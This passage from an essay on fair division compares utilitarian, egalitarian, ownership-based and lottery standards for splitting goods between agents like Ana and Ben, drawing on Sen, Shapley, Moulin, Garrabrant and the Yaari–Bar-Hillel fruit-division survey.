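If the agents have the same utility function, then equal weights, equal gains and equal ownership all give each of them half the good. The standards give different divisions when the agents' utility functions differ. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed on a common scale, on which Ana gets half as much utility as Ben from any amount. At γ = 1/2, her utility is 0.5√x and his is √(1−x), and neither gets anything without an agreement.

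Halving Ana's utility has the same effect on the sum as halving her weight. With equal weights, the ratio of her share to Ben's is therefore (1/2)² = 1/4, and she gets 20 per cent. Their gains are equal when 0.5√x = √(1−x), where x is Ana's share, which gives her 80 per cent. If each owns half at the start, each keeps half, because with only one good they have nothing to trade. Nash's solution also gives each of them half, because it does not depend on the units of utility.

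| Standard | Ana's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Equal gains | 80% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Equal ownership | 50% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Equal chances of the whole good | all or nothing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both agents prefer an equal split to a draw for the whole good, so equal chances matter mainly when the good is indivisible.

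### Sen's criticism and the utilitarian reply

Equality by one measure is often inequality by another. The London Review of Books piece *freer than others* illustrates this with food, one of Sen's favourite examples. People of different weight, age and health get different amounts of nutrition from the same meal.

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected to the division that equal weights produce. Suppose Ana gets less out of the good because of a disability. She would be worse off than Ben even with an equal share, and maximising the sum would give her a smaller one. According to the Equity Initiative, Sen also criticised the standard of equal utilities and went on to develop an approach based on people's capability and freedom to live the kind of life they value.

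A utilitarian can reply that the sum treats Ana and Ben equally in the way that matters, because a unit of utility counts the same whoever gets it. Raising Ana's share from 20 to 80 per cent increases her utility by 0.22 and reduces Ben's by 0.45. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben would have an expected utility of 0.56 when Ana's share is 20 per cent and 0.45 when it is 80 per cent. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, trace this argument for the sum to William Vickrey and Harsanyi.

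The utilitarian can add that disabilities often create needs rather than scaling down the value of everything. Maximising the sum gives more to people with unmet needs. In the earlier example where Ana needs 0.3 of the good to survive and Ben needs 0.1, equal weights give Ana 60 per cent. This is a good answer to Sen's criticism in the case of someone who needs a wheelchair, but the criticism still applies to someone whose illness dulls every pleasure.

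Equal gains have the opposite fault, since they can require one person to give up nearly everything so that the other gains very little. If Ana got only a tenth as much utility as Ben from any amount of the good, she would need 99 per cent of it to be as well off as he is, and each would have a utility of 0.10.

### Efficiency weights and equity weights

Shapley distinguished two uses of weights. The first is to determine which outcome is best. Efficiency weights, which we have called implied weights, are the weights for which an outcome maximises the weighted sum. The second is to compare gains, by asking how much each unit of Ana's utility would have to count for her gain to equal Ben's. Equity weights are the weights for which the agents' weighted gains are equal.

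Every division that gives both agents something has weights of both kinds. The weights below are for the case where Ana gets half as much utility as Ben from any amount.

| Ana's share | Ana's efficiency weight | Ana's equity weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

As Ana's share rises, her efficiency weight rises, because the group must favour her more to choose that division. Her equity weight falls, because she has more utility and each unit can count for less. The two weights are equal only when she gets half. That division is Nash's solution, as is any division where the same weights maximise the weighted sum and equalise the weighted gains.

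Matveenko reports that in 1981 Menahem Yaari interpreted Shapley's two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian. This lets us sort theories of justice by how they use weights. Utilitarians and egalitarians both choose weights, but the former maximise the weighted sum and the latter equalise the weighted gains. Someone who follows Nash requires the same weights to do both, so they can't choose the weights freely.

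It also shows that we can learn little about a theory from a single division. A utilitarian who gives Ana a weight of 0.8 and an egalitarian who weights both agents equally will each give her 80 per cent. But if a cure made Ana's utility function the same as Ben's, the egalitarian would reduce her share to 50 per cent, while the utilitarian, keeping the same weights, would raise it to 94 per cent.

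Equity weights need not be equal, and a community may already have views about them. Matveenko quotes Ken Binmore, who reports that psychologists found people consider an outcome fair when each person's gain is proportional to their "social index". For example, electricians and carpenters may want to keep the ratio of their wages the same when everyone gets a rise. A person's equity weight is then the inverse of their index, so people with higher social standing have lower weights.

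In Matveenko's own model, public opinion allows a range of weights, and an arbitrator chooses both an outcome and weights from that range to make the smallest weighted gain as large as possible. If opinion allows any two positive weights whose product is 1, the arbitrator's best weights for given gains g₁ and g₂ make both weighted gains equal to √(g₁g₂). The arbitrator therefore chooses the outcome with the largest g₁g₂, which is again Nash's solution. If the agents differ in their power to shape opinion, the result is the asymmetric Nash solution. The community may sincerely regard that outcome as fair, even though agents with better access to politicians and the media helped set its standard of fairness.

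### From the sum to the smallest utility

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, shows that the sum, the product and the smallest utility belong to one family of rules. He requires that a continuous ranking of positive utilities treat all agents alike and improve when anyone gains. An agent who is equally well off under two options must not affect how they rank. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number must not change the ranking either. Finally, moving utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one must never make matters worse if it narrows the gap and keeps the total the same. The only rules that remain maximise

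Σuᵖ with 0 < p ≤ 1, Σlog u, or −Σu^(−q) with q > 0.

When p = 1, the rule is the plain sum, and the sum of logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. As q grows, the rule approaches leximin, which makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible and breaks ties by doing the same for the next worst-off. Ana's share rises along the family, from 20 per cent at p = 1 to 39 at p = 1/2, 50 for the logarithm, 61 at q = 1 and close to 80 when q is very large.

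The choice among these rules depends partly on which comparisons the agents can make. Maximizing the sum requires comparable units of utility, while maximizing the product requires only a zero point for each agent. Leximin requires only judgments about who is better off than whom. Ana and Ben could agree that she is worse off at an equal split without knowing by how much, and under leximin she would then get a larger share.

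### Equal chances

Suppose Ana and Ben inherit a piano that nobody will buy, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. They can be equal only before they know who will get it, for example if they agree to toss a fair coin. But a group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities is maximising expected utility, so it never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. A fair draw gives Ben a chance at the piano that he doesn't have if the group hands it to Ana, and Diamond thought a group should be able to prefer the draw for that reason.

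Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a further draw adds nothing, because we can regard chance as having already decided who would be born as Ana and who as Ben. This argument is too permissive, because it would also justify an arbitrator giving every heirloom to Ana, since anyone might have been born as her.

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends expected utility by asking why the coin toss appeals to us. Losing a public toss may hurt Ben less than being passed over, and Ana may enjoy the piano more if Ben had a chance too. If these effects are worth an extra 0.1 to each of them, the sum of their utilities is 1.2 with the toss and 1 without it, so even a plain utilitarian prefers to toss. A coin is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin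 in secret, and doubts that we would still give up expected utility for the sake of the toss.

Peitler thinks an arbitrator can be fair by considering both agents equally, even if only one of them wins. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which boasts that its arbitrators "do not split the baby" and decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But one party to a legal dispute usually has the better claim, so the figure is weak evidence about what is fair between two people with equally good claims.

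Peitler expresses his view of rationality as two conditions. An outcome that is best when lotteries are impossible must still be among the best when they become possible, and if two outcomes are both best, so is any lottery between them. Together with some standard conditions, these lead to the relative utilitarian solution, which selects the outcomes with the largest sum of the agents' rescaled gains. Under this solution, giving the piano to either agent is as good as holding a lottery for it, whatever the odds.

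The secret coin is a strong argument against an arbitrator who values draws for their own sake, but bargainers have a different reason to toss a coin. Before the draw, Ben expects a utility of 0.5 from a fair coin and 0 from an agreement that gives Ana the piano, so he would agree only to the coin. He has to trust the coin, but he can agree to it without a theory of why draws are fair.

Equal chances can also mean several things when groups differ in size. In an example of Moulin's, five boats are sinking and a rescuer can help only one. A fair draw would give everyone the same chance of survival, but Moulin believes that no rescuer would hesitate to help the fullest boat. He feels differently about people who share a radio with five stations. Suppose six of ten colleagues like one station, and each of the others likes a different one. Maximizing the sum of their utilities would mean playing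 the popular station all day. Under leximin, each station would play for a fifth of the time. Maximizing Nash's product would give the popular station 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Everyone would then have an equal say, as if each colleague chose the station for a tenth of the day.

### Fairness between possible futures

Scott Garrabrant, who writes about the theory of rational agents, keeps the preference for fair draws and gives up the independence axiom, which conflicts with it. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and some third prospect C to the same lottery with B in place of A.

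In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a wonderful job in California, which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already benefits Bob so much. This breaks the independence axiom, since adding a chance of California has reversed their choice between Atlanta and Boston.

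Nash's product behaves this way with the following utilities, which we have chosen for illustration.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Product | 3 | 6 | 20 |

Without the job, Boston has a higher product than Atlanta. But with an 80 per cent chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, and the product is 18.0. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 2 and 8.6, and the product is 17.2.

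A critic might try to profit from the couple by offering, once the job has fallen through, to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They should apparently accept, since they now face a simple choice between the two cities. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because the plan was fair to Bob when they made it. Some readers weren't convinced, since the Bob who must live in Atlanta gained nothing from the chance of living in California. One suggested that Bob could compensate Alice with money instead. Garrabrant agrees that this would be better if it were possible, but assumes that it isn't.

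The couple's plan is closer to a weighted sum than the dispute suggests. On these numbers, Alice's implied weight is 0.60 when the only options are Atlanta and Boston, and 0.79 when Bob also has his chance of the job. If they fix her weight at 0.79 when they make the plan and keep it there, Atlanta still has the higher weighted sum after the bad news. Once the weight is fixed, they act like any agent that maximises expected utility. The rule that set the weights is what violates independence, because it took Bob's prospects into account.

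Ngo cites Garrabrant to support his objection to merging agents. Alice and Bob might want their merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utility functions can't include a new value. This is true only of values that neither of them holds. If both dislike unfair treatment, their utility functions already include that dislike, and so does the sum. Ngo's objection is more serious for situations they didn't foresee, where they may want a guarantee of fair treatment that holds even when breaking it would increase the total.

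Some writers on LessWrong propose that a merged agent maximise a weighted geometric mean,

u₁^ψ · u₂^(1−ψ),

where ψ lies between 0 and 1. It can select any efficient outcome that a weighted sum can. If an outcome maximises the sum with a weight of w for Ana, it maximises the geometric mean when ψ is her part of the weighted total, w·u₁/(w·u₁ + (1−w)·u₂). In Ana's case, this gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three divisions, the same as her shares. When zero utility means no agreement, the rule is the asymmetric Nash solution under another name.

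Maximizing the geometric mean with ψ = 1/2 divides Alice and Bob's cake equally, as Nash's solution does. The mean is zero if either gets nothing, so maximizing it always gives both of them some cake as long as both exponents are positive. But the agents have to agree on what counts as zero. If Alice's utility starts at 0.5 because she has already eaten, maximizing the product (a + 0.5)(1 − a) gives her only a quarter of the cake.

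*Total utilitarianism is fine* argues that maximising the plain sum of utilities is enough. If Alice and Bob dislike unequal divisions of cake, their utility functions should be concave, and maximising the sum will then divide the cake between them. If their utilities are linear, each would accept a fair gamble for the whole cake. The post imagines Charlie, who will be born as Alice or Bob but doesn't know which, and argues that he has no reason to be more cautious than they would be. On this view, a group that maximises the sum of the logarithms of their utilities has written down the wrong utility functions.

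The argument works for choices between outcomes that are certain. It doesn't cover Nash's rule for lotteries, which takes the logarithm of each agent's expected utility. That rule ranks a coin toss for the piano above either of its results. If we put the logarithm inside the agents' utility functions instead, the loser's utility is minus infinity, and the toss becomes as bad as giving the piano to either agent. No change to the utility functions can make a sum rank the toss strictly above both results, unless the agents care about the toss itself.

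The post also assumes that a person's attitude to their own risks should determine how the group treats inequality. Ana might happily bet her whole share on a coin flip and still object if the group gave everything to Ben without a flip. Anyone who considers attitudes to risk and to inequality separate will find Charlie's caution reasonable.

### Fruit for Jones and Smith

When there are several goods to trade, equal ownership leads to an unequal split. Yaari and Bar-Hillel describe a rule that gives each of two people half of every good and then lets them trade at market prices. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this rule as the right basis for a theory of justice. In a large enough population, it is the only rule under which no group prefers what another group of the same size received.

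Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested this and other rules by asking people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Both men want only vitamin F. Jones gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith gets 50 from either fruit. They can't trade afterwards.

Under equal ownership, Jones and Smith would each start with six grapefruit and six avocados. Since the two fruits are worth the same to Smith, he trades one for one, and Jones swaps all his avocados for Smith's grapefruit. Jones ends up with 1,200 milligrams instead of 600, and Smith still has 600. This division also maximises the total and Nash's product. Only 2 per cent of respondents chose it. The great majority gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams.

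Other groups answered variations of the question. In some, Smith's body made poorer use of the fruit. In others, the numbers described tastes, with Jones willing to pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith willing to pay a lower price for either. In another, the numbers described only what each man believed about the fruits' vitamin content. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

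| What Smith gets from each fruit | Respondents | Half of each fruit | Equal benefit | Largest total | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs: 50 mg | 163 | 8 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Needs: 20 mg | 146 | 4 | 82 | 3 | 11 |
| Needs: 9.1 mg | 52 | 17 | 38 | 12 | 33 |
| Tastes: worth 50 cents a pound | 122 | 9 | 28 | 35 | 28 |
| Tastes: worth 20 cents a pound | 102 | 12 | 6 | 47 | 35 |
| Beliefs: 50 mg, in his opinion | 145 | 34 | 51 | 7 | 8 |

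Most respondents thus shared Sen's concern when the difference was one of need. When the amount Smith's body got from each fruit fell from 50 to 20 milligrams, they gave him more fruit. But most rejected equal benefit at 9.1 milligrams, where it would have left Jones with only two grapefruit.

With tastes, the division with the largest total became the most popular choice. But the evidence that people penalise weaker tastes is mixed. When Smith's price fell from 50 to 20 cents, more respondents gave Jones all the grapefruit, but the share who gave him at least eight fell from 87 to 75 per cent. Moulin similarly distinguishes needs from tastes when a town chooses a site on a single long road. He favours the site with the shortest total travel for a swimming pool, but leans towards the midpoint for a police station, since it protects the most distant residents.

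Whether Ana should get 20 or 80 per cent may depend on why she gets less utility. Most of these respondents would probably lean towards 80 if she digests the good poorly, but more of them would lean towards 20 if she just likes it less. Her utility function is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on utilities cannot treat them differently.

When asked the question about beliefs, a third of respondents split each fruit equally, although both men would prefer a division that gave Jones nine grapefruit and Smith the rest. Yaari and Bar-Hillel offer a defence of the equal split. Jones believes that moving to the other division would cut Smith's vitamins from 600 to 300 milligrams, so he should refuse it if he cares about Smith, and Smith has a similar reason to refuse for Jones's sake. As with the duel, each man's reason for agreeing implies that the other is making a mistake.

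Another question involved no mutual gain. Two brothers inherit $1,000, but Reuben is sure the estate is worth $1,200 and Simeon is sure it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent gave each brother $500, and 48 per cent gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would believe he had received half.

A final version of the question still concerned the men's needs, but changed how they arose. Jones needs the vitamin in grapefruit, and has to eat half an avocado with each grapefruit to absorb it. Smith needs only the vitamin in avocados. The men can reach exactly the same combinations of benefits as in the original question, yet only 37 per cent of respondents chose 800 units each, and 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. Only avocados are useful to both men, and the second division gives each of them six, so respondents may have been sharing the avocados equally instead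 of the benefits.

Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, who had five minutes for one question at the end of an entrance examination. Economists and graduate students gave similar answers to several of the same questions. The form listed the amount of vitamins each man would get under every division, which may have drawn attention to the division that gave them equal amounts. But the form is unlikely to explain the large differences between the answers about needs and those about tastes, because both versions used the same layout. Popular judgments can also be wrong. Yaari and Bar-Hillel conclude that no sweeping rule is likely to be adequate.

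### Who is counted

All four standards begin with a list of people. Equal weights are equal only among the people on the list, and anyone left out has a weight of zero. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara all have the same claim to the good and the same utility function, √s for a share s. With equal weights, each gets a third, with a utility of 0.58. If Ana and Ben leave Clara out, they each get half, with a utility of 0.71, and Clara gets nothing. Their agreement is still efficient, and it is equal between the two of them.

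If Ana values Clara's utility at half her own, Clara has some protection even though she isn't on the list. Equal weights on Ana and Ben then give Clara an effective weight half as large as each of theirs, and she gets 11 per cent, which she would lose if Ana stopped caring about her.

The agents could avoid the problem by listing everyone whom the decision might affect. This is safe with the sum, the product and leximin because they satisfy Moulin's condition about unaffected agents, so adding a bystander who is equally well off either way doesn't change the choice. Other rules lack this property. Suppose a group ranks outcomes by total utility minus half the gap between its best-off and worst-off members. It prefers utilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for Ana and Ben to utilities of 1 and 0.3, by 1 to 0.95. If it also counts a destitute neighbour whose utility is 0 in both cases, it prefers the unequal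 division, by 0.8 to 0.75.

A long list also causes problems for some normalisations. Suppose a neighbour slightly prefers that Ben get the piano, because his walls are thicker. If the group scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 over these two options, her mild preference counts as much as Ana's wish to own a piano. The group can avoid this by setting the scale over a wider range of outcomes, including some that matter a great deal to the neighbour.

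Rules based on the disagreement point exclude people in another way. Clara can claim a share of the gains from an agreement only if the agreement needs her consent. A young child or someone not yet born can't refuse a deal or make a counteroffer, so a bargain among the adults leaves them out unless an adult speaks for them. Equal ownership can also exclude people, because somebody must first decide who the owners are. Ana and Ben both gain by leaving Clara out, so their agreement on a list of owners is no evidence that the list is fair.
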